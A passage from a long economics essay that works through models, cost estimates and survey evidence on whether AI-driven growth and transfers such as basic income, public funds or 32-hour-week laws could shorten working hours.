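| 150% | 1,110 | 0 | 1,110 |

In this example, the worker needs unearned income equal to 90 per cent of her previous earnings before she cuts her week to 15 hours. She then spends 30 per cent more than before.

Growth that raises her wage and her unearned income in the same proportion leaves *T*/*w* unchanged, so she becomes richer but works the same hours. A fall in her wage, however, can lead her to stop working even if *T* doesn't rise. With an unearned income of 666 a week, she works 15 hours a week at a wage of 20 an hour, and stops working if the wage drops below about 12.

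The worker may gain free time without being any better off. If her wage halves to 10 and she receives 288 a week, she works about 18 hours and spends 465, which she values exactly as much as working 37 hours and spending 740. If she receives less than 288, she has more leisure than before but is worse off.

#### Payments that end when she takes a job

This assumes that she keeps *T* whether or not she works. If she would lose the payment by working, a much smaller one can be enough to make her quit. Korinek and Juelfs call the payment that would make up for giving up work entirely a compensating differential. In the example it is 328 a week, or 44 per cent of her earnings, because she also gets 37 hours back. She would quit for any larger payment that depended on her not working.

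A benefit that people lose by taking a job reduces hours cheaply but is a poor way to create a leisurely society. At 328 a week she is no better off than when she worked, and she would lose the money if she worked 15 hours a week. Forecasters who assume generous benefits should therefore state whether people lose them by taking a job.

### Comparing the example with measured behaviour

Each extra dollar of *T* cuts her earnings by 67 cents, so her marginal propensity to earn is −0.67. The main lottery and cash-trial estimates all show a weaker response, from about −0.1 to −0.5. If earnings fell in a straight line as unearned income rose, those estimates would imply the following amounts.

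| Marginal propensity to earn | *T* for a 15-hour week, as a multiple of original earnings | *T* to stop working |
|---|---|---|
| −0.67 (the example) | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 1.2 | 2 |
| −0.28 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| −0.1 | 6 | 10 |

The straight-line estimate may be too high or too low. It probably understates the amounts at the bottom of the range, because the people who most want to stop working do so first, and more money then affects only people who are more attached to their jobs. A third of the biggest Massachusetts lottery winners still had earnings from work six years after winning, while the worked example predicts that none would.

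This calculation may overstate the income needed for people with fixed hours to stop working. Someone who can work only 40 hours a week or not at all will keep working if the payment is small and quit if it is large enough, so a trial of small payments would miss most of the response. If automation halved wages, which none of the studies tested, the same payment would equal the pay for twice as many hours of work.

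The choice of utility function matters as much as the estimates. With the MaCurdy function and the values used earlier (*s* at 1.75 and *e* at 0.5), a *T* of 90 per cent of earnings gives a 25-hour week, and a 15-hour week requires a *T* of 2.4 times earnings. One to two times current earnings is a reasonable range for planning, and 0.9 times is optimistic. The rest of the calculation uses 0.9, because a scheme that fails at that level also fails at higher ones.

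### What it would cost

Suppose earnings are 60 per cent of a country's output and each worker receives *T* equal to 90 per cent of her original earnings. The payments cost 0.9 × 60, or 54 per cent of output. As long as wages keep pace with growth, *T* has to grow too, and the cost stays at 54 per cent however rich the country becomes. If output triples while wages stay the same, the same payments cost 18 per cent of output.

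A country could not pay the 54 per cent. If earnings are 60 per cent of output, capital income is only 40 per cent, so part of the money would have to come from the wages it was meant to replace. People would also produce less. If each hour no longer worked reduces output by the hourly wage, cutting the week from 37 hours to 15 reduces output from 100 to 64. The remaining earnings and the payments would add up to 78, which is more than the country would produce.

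In the tripled economy the same cut in hours reduces output from 300 to 264, and earnings and payments still total 78. That leaves 70 per cent of output for investment, public services and the machines' owners.

The example also shows how low the labour share must fall. Suppose everyone is alike, people spend all income, and they share capital income equally. Each person then spends her share of total output, and with a labour share *L* the condition for her best choice of hours becomes

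*L*/*h* = *b*/(112 − *h*)

For a 15-hour week, labour's share of income, *L*, has to be about 31 per cent, or about 25 per cent if the country invests a fifth of its output in new machines and buildings. At 53 per cent, close to the latest figure for American businesses, sharing out all capital income would bring the week down only to about 23 hours.

Several simplifications make the bill look smaller than it would be.

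- The calculation pays only people with jobs. Worldwide, about 59 per cent of people aged 15 and over have one, and paying all of them the same amount raises 54 per cent to 92, and 18 per cent to 31. Money now spent on pensions and benefits could cover part of this.
- With a marginal propensity to earn of −0.28, the payments would cost 42 per cent of tripled output instead of 18. At −0.1 they would cost more than all of it.
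- If many people work less, wages rise, which Korinek and Juelfs prove in their model and welcome as a second gain for workers. But *T* then falls relative to the wage, so hours drop less than the example suggests. The effect disappears once the cost of a machine caps the wage.
- The calculation leaves out the side effects of the taxes, which could discourage work or drive capital abroad.

### Who would receive the income

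#### Shares that people already own

If ownership stayed as it is, few people would receive enough to stop working. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

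At a return of 5 per cent, a family needs capital worth 18 times its annual earnings to replace 90 per cent of those earnings. According to Korinek and Juelfs, the median American family's net worth covers about two years of income, and 47 per cent of families own no shares, even indirectly through pension funds. If wages fell below the cost of living, most families would soon run out of savings and fall into the first of the four situations in the table.

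#### Basic income

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The amounts under discussion are far below 90 per cent of earnings. Korinek and Juelfs calculated in 2022 that paying every American 1,000 dollars a month would take almost all federal revenue. That payment would replace less than a third of the example worker's pay.

*T* also has to keep up with wages, because a fixed payment would soon stop affecting hours in a growing economy. Korinek and Juelfs propose starting small and tying the payment to the part of national income that does not go to labour, so that it grows automatically as machines take over more work. Growiec and colleagues think owners of capital would lobby for the payment to grow more slowly than that. They call this worry speculative, but it applies to any scheme that a small group funds every year.

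Automation could eliminate the income tax revenue that usually funds benefits. Wossnig simulated this for Britain, with automation putting people out of work. In the simulation, funding benefits from income tax alone left the state with little wealth. Adding a levy on digital services and a withholding tax covered the benefits and built up a public fund worth more than twice the country's annual output.

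Growiec and colleagues argue that the tax should fall on computers and robots rather than on AI software. A "token tax" on the use of AI models could raise money in the short run. But software is easy to copy and hardware isn't, so in their model hardware becomes the bottleneck. Nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of hardware, and software's share falls to zero. This result depends on their assumption that better software cannot easily make up for a shortage of machines.

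A tax on profits would not necessarily slow automation. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm automates up to the point that maximizes its profit. Taxing all profits at the same rate does not change that point, and neither does a basic income. The paper counts this against both policies because it aims to stop firms from automating too much, but it is an advantage in a tax meant to raise revenue. The model does not settle whether firms would move abroad to avoid the tax, which Growiec and colleagues consider the main practical obstacle to taxing capital.

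*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) estimates how productive AI would have to be to pay for a transfer of 11 per cent of output. If governments kept collecting their current share of AI profits, AI would need to be 5.6 times as productive as existing automation. If they collected a third of the profits, 3.2 times would be enough. For a transfer of 5 per cent of output, the thresholds fall to 3.3 and 1.9. These conditions are much easier to meet than full automation, but the transfer is small. Split among all adults, 11 per cent of output would give each about 11 per cent of a worker's average earnings, enough to shorten the working week in the example by less than three hours.

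#### Public funds and universal basic capital

Universal basic capital gives people a share of capital income instead of cash. A public fund could hold the shares for them, or each person could have an account. Growiec and colleagues see two advantages over basic income: the payments grow with the capital stock without any indexing rule, and owners have less reason to hide profits from the tax authorities every year. They add that people must not be able to sell their holdings, because some would, and ownership would become concentrated again.

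American politicians and AI companies have made several such proposals in 2026. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his Senate office says a 5 per cent annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than 1,000 dollars. It also says the companies would bear any losses if their value fell, which is true only in the sense that the government would not have paid for the shares. The fund would still lose value, and the dividend would shrink.

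The idea has support outside the left. President Trump spoke that month of giving the public "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered 5 per cent of the company's equity (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake*, 2026). If all the companies covered by Sanders's bill gave 5 per cent instead of 50, the dividend would be about 100 dollars.

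The table compares these amounts with what the example requires. The worker earns 38,480 dollars a year at 20 dollars an hour.

| Source of unearned income | Dollars a year | Share of her earnings | Her working week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's 5 per cent, applied to all the largest AI companies | about 100 | 0.3% | 36.9 hours |
| Sanders's fund | about 1,000 | 3% | 36.4 hours |
| Median portfolio of families that own shares directly (25,000 dollars), at 5 per cent | 1,250 | 3% | 36.2 hours |
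| Basic income of 1,000 dollars a month | 12,000 | 31% | 29 hours |
| Needed for a 15-hour week | about 34,600 | 90% | 15 hours |

Sanders's fund would have to be about 34 times as large to pay for a 15-hour week. His office expects the fund to grow if the AI companies do, and they might well grow that much if machines took over most work. The proposal is therefore better understood as insurance against falling wages than as a way to pay for leisure now.

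A fund outside the United States has the added problem that the most valuable companies are foreign. *A Piece of the Machine*, by the British MP Liam Byrne (2026), calls for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build the machines and share the wealth. In Wossnig's model, foreign owners end up with most of Britain's capital, so a fund that invested only in British firms would miss much of the gain. One remedy, which Growiec and colleagues attribute to Garman (2025), is to base each company's contribution on its sales in the country rather than on where it keeps its capital.

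Funding this income is hardest in countries with little capital of their own. Korinek and Juelfs calculate that paying everyone in the world $100 a year would cost $790 billion, about what the ten most profitable corporations earned in 2021. No institution can currently raise taxes on that scale across borders.

#### Shorter hours at full pay

An employer could also give workers free time by paying the old weekly wage for a shorter week. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI suggests in a policy paper that employers and unions test a 32-hour week at full pay and make it permanent if productivity holds up. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and The Decoder's summary gives no cost for the shorter week.

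Cutting the working week from 40 hours to 32 on the same weekly pay raises the hourly wage by 25 per cent, so output per hour has to rise by 25 per cent to keep the employer's labour cost per unit the same. Going from 37 hours to 15 requires output per hour to rise about 2.5-fold, with all of the gain going to workers. Cutting hours this way requires no tax or share ownership, but it gives nothing to people without jobs. It also stops working if machines become cheaper than workers, since no employer would then keep paying the old weekly wage for fewer hours.

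A higher hourly wage also affects working hours differently from unearned income. In the example, a worker on 2.5 times her old hourly wage still wants to work 37 hours a week, because the income and substitution effects cancel. She would work 15 hours a week only if her employer or the law limited her hours.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, treats long-term income support as a last resort, to be used only if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He suggests funding it with taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains, or setting up universal capital accounts. Before that, he would use subsidies to keep people employed, such as tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. Under this plan, working hours would fall later than if people received income support first.

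### Who should stop working first

Korinek and Juelfs also ask who should work when not everyone needs to. They imagine a utilitarian planner who sets everyone's hours and spending to maximize total wellbeing, counting each person equally. The planner gives everyone the same spending and assigns more hours to people who produce more. As income from machines rises, the least productive people stop working first and the most productive last.

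Suppose two women have the preferences in the example, and one produces 20 an hour and the other 30. On her own and with no unearned income, each would work 37 hours.

| Machine income per person, per week | Hours, woman producing 20 | Hours, woman producing 30 | Spending, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 50 | 925 |
| 500 | 2 | 38 | 1,090 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 22 | 1,331 |
| 1,700 | 0 | 0 | 1,700 |

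The two women value free time equally, so society loses less output when the less productive one takes an hour off. Korinek and Juelfs say she has a comparative advantage in leisure. They contrast this with welfare systems that make people with low productivity work for their benefits, and with unequal ownership, which lets rich people stop working however productive they are while poor people go on doing work of little value.

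A basic income leads to the same order without a planner. If both women receive 1,200 a week, each woman's reservation wage is about 22 an hour, so the one who earns 20 stops working and the one who earns 30 works about 10 hours a week.

Korinek and Juelfs acknowledge that the planner's solution leaves the more productive woman worse off than the other, because she works more and spends the same. Many people would think this unfair, and she would have good reason to pretend to be less productive. She couldn't fool the planner, who knows everyone's productivity, but a government doesn't have that knowledge. It would have to let productive people keep some of what they earn, which means unequal spending.

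The finance economist Ben Charoenwong, in *Discussion of "Preparing for the (non-existent?) future of work"*, notes that the paper's prescriptions rest on its utilitarian view. If the planner gives one person's wellbeing more weight, that person works less and spends more. Korinek and Juelfs criticise the present distribution by working out the weights it implies. The best-off tenth of Americans spend at least four times as much as the worst-off tenth. Under a common assumption about how quickly extra spending loses its value, a planner would choose a fourfold gap only if he valued the best-off group's wellbeing 16 times as much. The number is sensitive to that assumption and leaves out incentives, so it is better as an illustration than as a measure of injustice.

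Work amenities, such as enjoyment of the job, can reverse the order in which people stop working. When Korinek and Juelfs add them to the model, people who enjoy their work enough should keep doing it even if they produce nothing of value, and the first to stop are those with both low productivity and low job satisfaction. To show that many people are in that position, they cite a Gallup survey in which nearly 85 per cent of employees worldwide were not engaged at work. This is weak evidence, since someone can be bored by her tasks and still value her colleagues' company or the routine.

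People may also underestimate how much they would miss work, or their work may benefit others, for example by keeping a workplace sociable or a town politically stable. In either case too many people would stop working, and the best policy in the model is a subsidy to work. Korinek and Juelfs doubt that governments could agree on how large these benefits are. They reject making payments conditional on work and want society to find other ways to provide company and structure, as it already does for many retired people. They expect this to take a generation, and accept that governments may need to support jobs until then for people who want them.

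## Allowing for employers, laws and bargaining over hours

So far the worker who earns 20 an hour has been free to choose any number of hours at that rate, but most people aren't. *Should Friday be the New Saturday?* (Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan, 2025) reports that about 30 per cent of full-time employees in Germany work exactly 40 hours a week and very few work less than 35. Forecasters therefore need to work out both how many hours people want and whether employers, unions and governments will let them work those hours.

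### Why jobs come with set hours

Some of the cost of employing a person doesn't depend on how long she works. Suppose her employer also pays 200 a week for her health insurance. At 40 hours she costs 1,000 a week, or 25 an hour. If the employer will pay 25 an hour in total for any schedule, then

weekly pay = 25 × *h* − 200

At 40 hours she still earns 800, but at 20 hours she earns 300 instead of 400, and at 15 hours 175 instead of 300. Each hour off now costs her 25. The effect is the same as giving her a raise and charging her a fixed weekly fee, so it pushes her towards a longer week. *Labor Market Responses to Rising Health Insurance Costs* (Cutler and Madrian, 1996) reports that rising insurance costs in the 1980s lengthened the hours of insured Americans by up to 3 per cent. For those workers, a 3 per cent increase would cancel about 14 years of the decline in the American week at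 its pace since 1970.

The economist and sociologist Juliet Schor gives further reasons in Behavioral Scientist's *Americans Are Overworked. Could AI Change That?*, an extract from her book on the four-day week. Extra hours from salaried staff cost the employer nothing, and 44 per cent of American employees were on salaries in 2022. Someone with a 40-hour job also has twice as much pay to lose as someone with a 20-hour job, so she is more careful about challenging her boss. And because short-hours jobs in the United States have traditionally offered no benefits and little chance of promotion, workers who choose them give up far more than the pay for the missing hours.

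Many jobs also need people to be at work at the same time. Labanca and Pozzoli (2022), in *Constraints on Hours within the Firm*, studied a 2010 Danish tax reform that changed how much people kept from an extra hour of work. Employees changed their hours in response only in firms with looser rules on hours, where some of their colleagues changed their hours too. Lottery studies may therefore understate how much people would respond if everyone received money, since a winner who wants a three-day week has to fit in with colleagues who didn't win.

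Law firms show how people can end up working longer than any of them would like. Partners want to promote associates who are willing to work hard, and they judge this partly by the hours each associate bills. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, found that associates work inefficiently long hours as a result. An associate who cuts her hours alone looks less committed. If everyone cut their hours by the same proportion, the partners could still rank them, so a limit on everyone's hours could leave all the associates better off.

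### Wanted and actual hours

Respondents to the German survey say how many hours they would work if they could choose and their income changed to match. In 2019 full-time employees worked 42.7 hours a week on average and wanted to work 37.5. Similar questions in surveys elsewhere get very different answers.

| Full-time employees | Want fewer hours | Want more hours |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2019 | More than two thirds | Fewer than one in ten |
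| Britain, 1991–2008 | 35 to 40 per cent | Few |
| United States, 2024 | Just over 20 per cent | Over 40 per cent |

The wording of the question matters a lot. Germany's official household survey leaves out the phrase "if you could choose", and about 90 per cent of its respondents want neither more nor fewer hours. Jarosch and colleagues suspect that people take that question to be about whether they are actually trying to change their hours. That is plausible, but it also suggests that many of the wishes in the table are mild.

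Evidence from workers' behaviour supports the American result. Lachowska, Mas and colleagues (2024), in *Work Hours Mismatch*, used payroll records from Washington State to see which employers people leave and which they move to. After allowing for wages, people tended to prefer employers who offered longer hours. Actual hours differed from preferred hours by about 15 per cent on average, usually because people had too few. The gap was largest in low-wage jobs, especially in shops, restaurants and hotels. Mid-career workers would work an extra hour for 50 to 60 per cent of their normal wage.

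This seems to contradict Schor's view that American employers want long hours, but both could be right about different workers. A firm that insures its salaried staff gains from having them work longer, while a restaurant that owes part-timers no benefits can save money by keeping their hours short. Many people don't have strong preferences about their hours. *Valuing alternative work arrangements* reports an experiment in which applicants for call-centre jobs chose between combinations of pay and schedule. The great majority would not give up any pay to choose their hours.

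Fixed hours explain only a little of why people work more than Keynes's 15-hour week. If all full-time workers got the hours they wanted, their average week would still be above 37 hours in Germany and would get about three hours longer in the United States. Wanted hours in Germany have shown no clear trend since 1985, which fits a *v* of zero better than one of 0.2. But the survey figures leave out part-timers, who made up 26 per cent of employees in 2019 and 19 per cent over the whole period, so the people who most want a short week may have dropped out of the sample.

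Jarosch and colleagues also estimated the value of a legal limit on hours by calculating how much each person would pay to move from their current hours to the capped ones. The best limit for Germany was about 37 hours a week. In the revised version of the paper, the gain is worth 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of national output, and high earners benefit most. These figures count only the effects on workers. When lower profits and tax revenue are included, as in the original version, the result depends on whether output per hour rises as hours fall. If it does, the best limit is 36 hours, but if it doesn't, any limit below 43 hours causes a small net loss.

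### How the week got shorter

In the early nineteenth century, American workers put in more than 70 hours a week, according to Senator Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek* (2026). Late in the century they went on strike for an eight-hour day. Ford gave its factory workers a five-day, 40-hour week in 1926. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 then set a standard week of 44 hours, which fell to 40 by 1940, as Sataua (2026) recounts in *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers...*. Employers could still ask for longer weeks but had to pay time and a half for the extra hours.

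By Friedman's figures, most of the long decline in the American workweek came before 1930, too early for federal law to have caused it, though the law may have kept hours from rising again. Strikes, higher wages and competition for workers all contributed in those decades, but nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

Longer holidays, which gave British men much of their extra free time, reduce annual working hours without changing the working week. American federal law still does not guarantee paid vacation. A bill to change that reached the Senate in August 2026, according to *Sen. Sanders Introduces Senate Companion Legislation to Magaziner's Guaranteed Paid Vacation Bill* (2026), from the office of Rep. Seth Magaziner.

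#### Unions and the gap with Europe

Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote argued in *Work and Leisure in the U.S. and Europe: Why So Different?* (2005) that unions and regulation explain most of the gap between American and European hours. They rejected a cultural explanation because Europeans worked more than Americans as late as the 1960s. They also thought people respond too weakly to taxes for Prescott's explanation to work. In their account, European unions in declining industries campaigned for shorter hours to share out the remaining jobs, under the slogan "work less, work all". As more people got long holidays, time off became more enjoyable because friends and family were free too, so people wanted more of it. The economists found little sign that these policies had raised employment.

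Gethin and Saez's results fit this account, since the link between high taxes and short hours disappears once they control for working-time rules. But the rules may reflect what people want, as Boppart and Krusell argue.

Schor estimates that since 1973 the United States has used less than 8 per cent of its productivity growth to shorten hours, and western Europe generally three to four times that share. This share is roughly *v* in the formula that multiplies hours by *g*^(−*v*), so *v* has been at most about 0.08 in the United States and perhaps 0.28 in western Europe. If productivity rose eightfold, a 36-hour week would shrink to about 30.5 hours at the American rate and 20 at the European one. This difference is larger than most disagreements about people's tastes would produce. The gap may overstate what unions can do, because European hours per person have moved slightly closer to American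 ones since the 1990s.

### Legislated cuts

France cut its standard week from 39 hours to 35, for large firms in 2000 and small ones in 2002. With *v* at 0.2, people would choose a cut that size themselves only after wages had risen by about 72 per cent, which takes 27 years at 2 per cent growth. Jarosch and colleagues note that the law seems not to have affected people who worked more than 48 hours a week.

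Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá measured the law's effects by using the two-year gap between its application to large and small firms. Hourly pay rose in large firms because employers largely kept monthly pay the same. Some employees took second jobs or moved to small firms where they could work longer, which suggests the law had cut their hours more than they wanted. Total employment did not change significantly. French government statisticians credited the reform with about 350,000 jobs, but the government cut employers' payroll taxes at the same time, which would have created some jobs anyway.

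Starting in 1985, West German unions negotiated shorter weeks one industry at a time. The economist Jennifer Hunt found that actual hours fell by nearly as much as the agreements specified, and that hourly pay rose enough to protect workers' earnings. She found little evidence of extra jobs. Unions and governments can therefore shorten the week faster than the wage models predict, but a forecaster should not assume that shorter weeks will create jobs for the unemployed.

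### Four-day-week trials

Most recent trials follow the 100-80-100 formula, in which employees keep all of their pay, work 80 per cent of their hours and aim to produce as much as before. Schor and her colleagues have studied 245 organisations with 8,700 employees in eight countries, according to Goldberg (2025), in *Book Review*. *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being*, by Wen Fan, Schor and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed published analysis and covers 2,896 employees of 141 organisations in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. Each organisation first reorganised its work to save time, then tried the shorter week for six months at full pay. Employees answered surveys before and after, and reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better mental and physical health after the trial. Those whose own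 hours fell furthest improved most. Employees at 12 companies that kept their old hours showed no such pattern.

In an earlier trial with 33 businesses and more than 900 workers, 97 per cent of employees wanted to continue and no company planned to go back, as Schawbel (2026) reports in *AI will not give you Fridays off*. Businesses that supplied figures reported 8 per cent more revenue over the six months.

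All of these organisations volunteered, so the results show what happens in firms whose managers had reason to think a shorter week would work. The 12 comparison companies were not chosen at random either. Employees also knew they could lose their day off if the results were bad, which gave them a reason to work harder for six months and to report that they felt well. The improvement in wellbeing is probably real, since extra free time at the same pay should please almost anyone. The evidence on output is much weaker, because revenue also depends on prices and demand.

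The workers' answers about pay are more informative. In the 33-firm trial, 42 per cent said they would want a raise of 26 to 50 per cent to return to five days. For a worker on 800 a week, that is 208 to 400 for eight more hours, or 26 to 50 an hour. Before the trial she worked those hours for 20 each. People often ask for more to give something up than they would have paid to get it, so these answers overstate how many would have taken a pay cut to get the day off.

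A firm can shorten its week without losing output by cutting wasted time, but it can cut the same waste only once. When Microsoft's Japanese office tried a four-day week, it limited meetings to 30 minutes and five people, and it reported a 40 per cent rise in productivity. Changes like these might take an office from 40 hours to 32. Going from 32 to 24 at the same weekly pay would require output per hour to rise by another third, and the office would already have shortened its meetings.

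### The argument over AI

Productivity has been rising for more than 200 years, and Dean Baker thinks AI calls for an old remedy, which is that "we shorten work hours". Workers in western Europe have done this, and Baker estimates that their average work year is roughly 20 per cent shorter than the American one. Schor cites an estimate by the Autonomy Institute, a British research group, that AI could allow 35 million American workers, or 28 per cent of the workforce, to move to 32 hours a week by 2033. By the same estimate, 128 million workers, or 71 per cent, could cut their hours by a tenth. The percentages cannot refer to the same workforce, since the first implies 125 million workers and the second 180 million. The estimate also covers only what higher productivity would allow and does not predict what employers would do.

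Sceptics expect employers to keep the time that automation saves. Schawbel, who has studied the four-day week for seven years, favours it but thinks companies will fill any hours AI saves with new tasks. Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, predicts in an article quoted by Futurism that a four-day week will come with "four days' worth of pay". In *Productivity, New Technologies, Working Time* (2026), the Australian economist Greg Jericho points out that real hourly pay in Australia nearly kept up with productivity in the 20 years before 1991, but has since risen by 42 per cent while productivity rose by 56 per cent.

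Sataua cites figures from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, that put productivity growth since 1979 at about 90 per cent and growth in typical workers' hourly pay at about 33 per cent. With *v* at 0.2, a 33 per cent raise shortens a 40-hour week to 37.8 hours, and a 90 per cent raise would have shortened it to 35.2. The sceptics are right that American workers have missed out, but if pay had kept up with productivity, the week would have been only about two and a half hours shorter. The European record shows that the sceptics' prediction does not always hold, but also that somebody has to bargain or legislate for shorter hours.

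#### The 32-hour bill

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Mark Takano announced that they would reintroduce the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act, which Sanders presented as a way for workers to share in the gains from AI. The bill would lower the threshold for overtime pay from 40 hours to 32 over four years, Sataua reports. It would also require overtime pay after eight hours in a day and double pay after 12, and it would forbid employers to cut weekly pay or benefits because of the change. It covers only employees who are entitled to overtime, so it would leave out many salaried staff.

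The effect of a 32-hour overtime threshold on hours would depend on how employers had to calculate overtime. Suppose a worker earns 20 an hour for a 40-hour week, or 800 a week. Cutting her week to 32 hours on the same pay costs the employer 25 an hour. If she stays on 40 hours and her overtime, at time and a half, is based on 20 an hour, she gets 880 a week, or 22 an hour, so keeping the long week is cheaper. If the 800 counts as pay for 32 hours, her basic rate is 25 and a 40-hour week costs 1,100, or 27.50 an hour, so the employer saves money per hour by shortening her week.

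Employers' groups object more to being required to shorten the working week than to the shorter week itself. The HR Policy Association accepts a 32-hour week where it makes sense for the business but opposes writing one into overtime law, according to *HRPA's Roger King Testifies Before Congress*. New Labor Forum reports that Spain's government planned to cut the standard week from 40 hours to 37.5 without loss of pay, and that business opposition split the governing coalition.

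Advanced automation could make these laws less effective. If a machine can do a worker's job for 22 an hour, her employer has no reason to replace her while she costs 20, but does once a shorter week at full pay raises her cost to 25. Unions would also lose leverage, since a strike does little harm to a firm whose machines keep working. Workers are therefore better placed to win shorter hours before machines can do their jobs.

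## Reading the evidence from workplaces that use AI

Many workers already use the AI tools at issue in the argument over a 32-hour week, so a forecaster can check what has happened to their hours. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 and found that 51.8 per cent had used generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, for work.

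### Where the saved time goes

The Korean workers listed their main tasks, reported how many hours they actively worked, excluding breaks, and estimated how much AI had changed the time each task took. The 37.4 per cent of workers who had used AI in the previous week cut their active working time by an average of 3.8 per cent, or about an hour and a half of a 40-hour week. Averaged across all workers, the saving was 1.4 per cent, or 34 minutes. The American working week has shrunk by about that much every seven years since 1970.

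Savings varied widely around the average, with around half of users saving little or no time and a few saving more than 20 per cent. On average, a single task accounted for about 70 per cent of a user's saving.

Suh and Oh asked workers to rate their current output, taking their output before AI as 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, so people who saved more time did not report larger increases in output. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly used the saved time to rest during working hours. Rest rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of AI users' time at work.

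Those 1.3 points account for only about a third of the 3.8 per cent of time that users saved. If both figures are right, users must also have spent 2 to 3 per cent less time at work, which would give them free time away from work. More likely, people's estimates of their own hours are too rough for the figures to match. Rest at work makes a job easier, and people who saved time were more satisfied even when their output was the same, but such rest does not let anyone go home earlier.

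Rest may also be temporary. Suppose a clerk is paid a fixed weekly wage to write 40 reports, and AI cuts the time they take by 3.8 per cent. She would earn nothing extra by writing more, so she rests in the time saved. Once her manager notices, he can ask for 41 or 42 reports at the same pay, leaving her little or no time to rest.

Danish workers gave a very different account. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed 25,000 people in 11 occupations where AI chatbots can help, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Of those who used chatbots, 85 per cent said they spent the saved time on other tasks, about 30 per cent said they did more of the same task, and fewer than 10 per cent said they took extra breaks or leisure. Part of the contrast may come from how rest was measured. The Korean researchers calculated it from people's hours,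 while the Danish survey asked about it directly, and people may not like to admit to resting on the job.

AI also creates work. About 17 per cent of Danish chatbot users whose employers promoted the tools took on new tasks because of them, compared with 8 per cent of other Danish users. More than a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking the output or making sure people used the tools properly. Ten per cent of teachers who had never used a chatbot also had extra work, mostly from monitoring how their students used AI.

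Workers sometimes expand their jobs without being asked. *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership from Harvard Business Review, describes an eight-month study in 2025 of an American technology company with about 200 employees. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed more than 40 people, and one of the researchers was on site two days a week. The company offered AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

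Product managers and designers began writing code, and engineers spent more time correcting their code. People sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, and kept several tasks running at once. One engineer said that "you just work the same amount or even more". Ye told Counts, a writer at Berkeley's business school, that employees felt momentum while using the tools but often felt busier and more stretched when they looked back.

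The field study is good evidence of how work can expand, but weak evidence of how often it does. It reports no figures for hours worked and has no comparison company, and people at a technology company are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most.

### Longer hours in exposed occupations

In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) looked for longer working hours in the American Time Use Survey, using one-day diaries from 124,385 people between 2004 and 2023. They left out the technology sector to study people who use AI rather than those who make it. The diaries do not record AI use, so the researchers estimated how exposed each occupation was to AI.

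1. They took the most frequently cited 1 per cent of American AI patents from each year, about 9,000 in total.
2. An OpenAI language model compared each patent with the official task list of each of about 950 occupations and scored the match from 1 to 10.
3. They added up each occupation's scores over five years and ranked the occupations from 1 to 100 in each year.

Computer systems managers and management analysts rank near the top in exposure to AI, and barbers, dancers and meat packers near the bottom. Workers in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure worked 2.25 hours a week more than similar workers at the 25th, and had 1.55 hours less leisure. When Jiang and colleagues compared each occupation with itself over time, the effect on work fell to 1.15 hours. They also used a separate measure of exposure to generative AI to compare 2022 with 2023, before and after most people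 had heard of ChatGPT. There, the same difference in exposure was associated with 3.75 more hours of work and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure.

#### Bargaining power

Jiang and colleagues argue that AI lengthens the working week when it makes people more productive but leaves them little of the gain. In the wage models' terms, an hour off then costs more in lost pay, but workers do not become rich enough for the income effect to offset this.

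The paper's evidence on bargaining power supports the argument. Hours rose less with AI where workers could easily change employer. In places and occupations where many employers competed for staff, the rise was 0.75 hours smaller. Where employers had the most vacancies relative to their workforce, it was 2.9 hours smaller, which removes most or all of the effect. The abstract reports that hours rose most in "competitive" labour markets, meaning those where workers compete for jobs rather than employers for staff.

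Competition between sellers has a similar effect. When rivals sell nearly identical products, customers get most of the gain through lower prices or better service, and firms have less to share with staff. In industries where firms had more power over prices, the increase in working hours was 0.6 to 1.55 hours smaller, though the lower estimate could be due to chance.

Monitoring may also lengthen working hours. After many jobs became remote during the pandemic, employees in occupations more exposed to AI surveillance tools worked 2.2 hours a week longer. Self-employed people, who have no boss monitoring them, showed no such rise.

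#### Other explanations

The result held in many checks, including a different method of scoring patents and a sample limited to hourly-paid workers. But exposure scores measure how closely two pieces of text match, and high-scoring occupations differ from the others in many ways. Highly exposed occupations such as management analysis employ many graduates, whose leisure has grown less than other people's since 1985, so the gap in hours could have widened without AI. Jiang and colleagues adjust for each person's education, but not for the growing difference in leisure between graduates and non-graduates.

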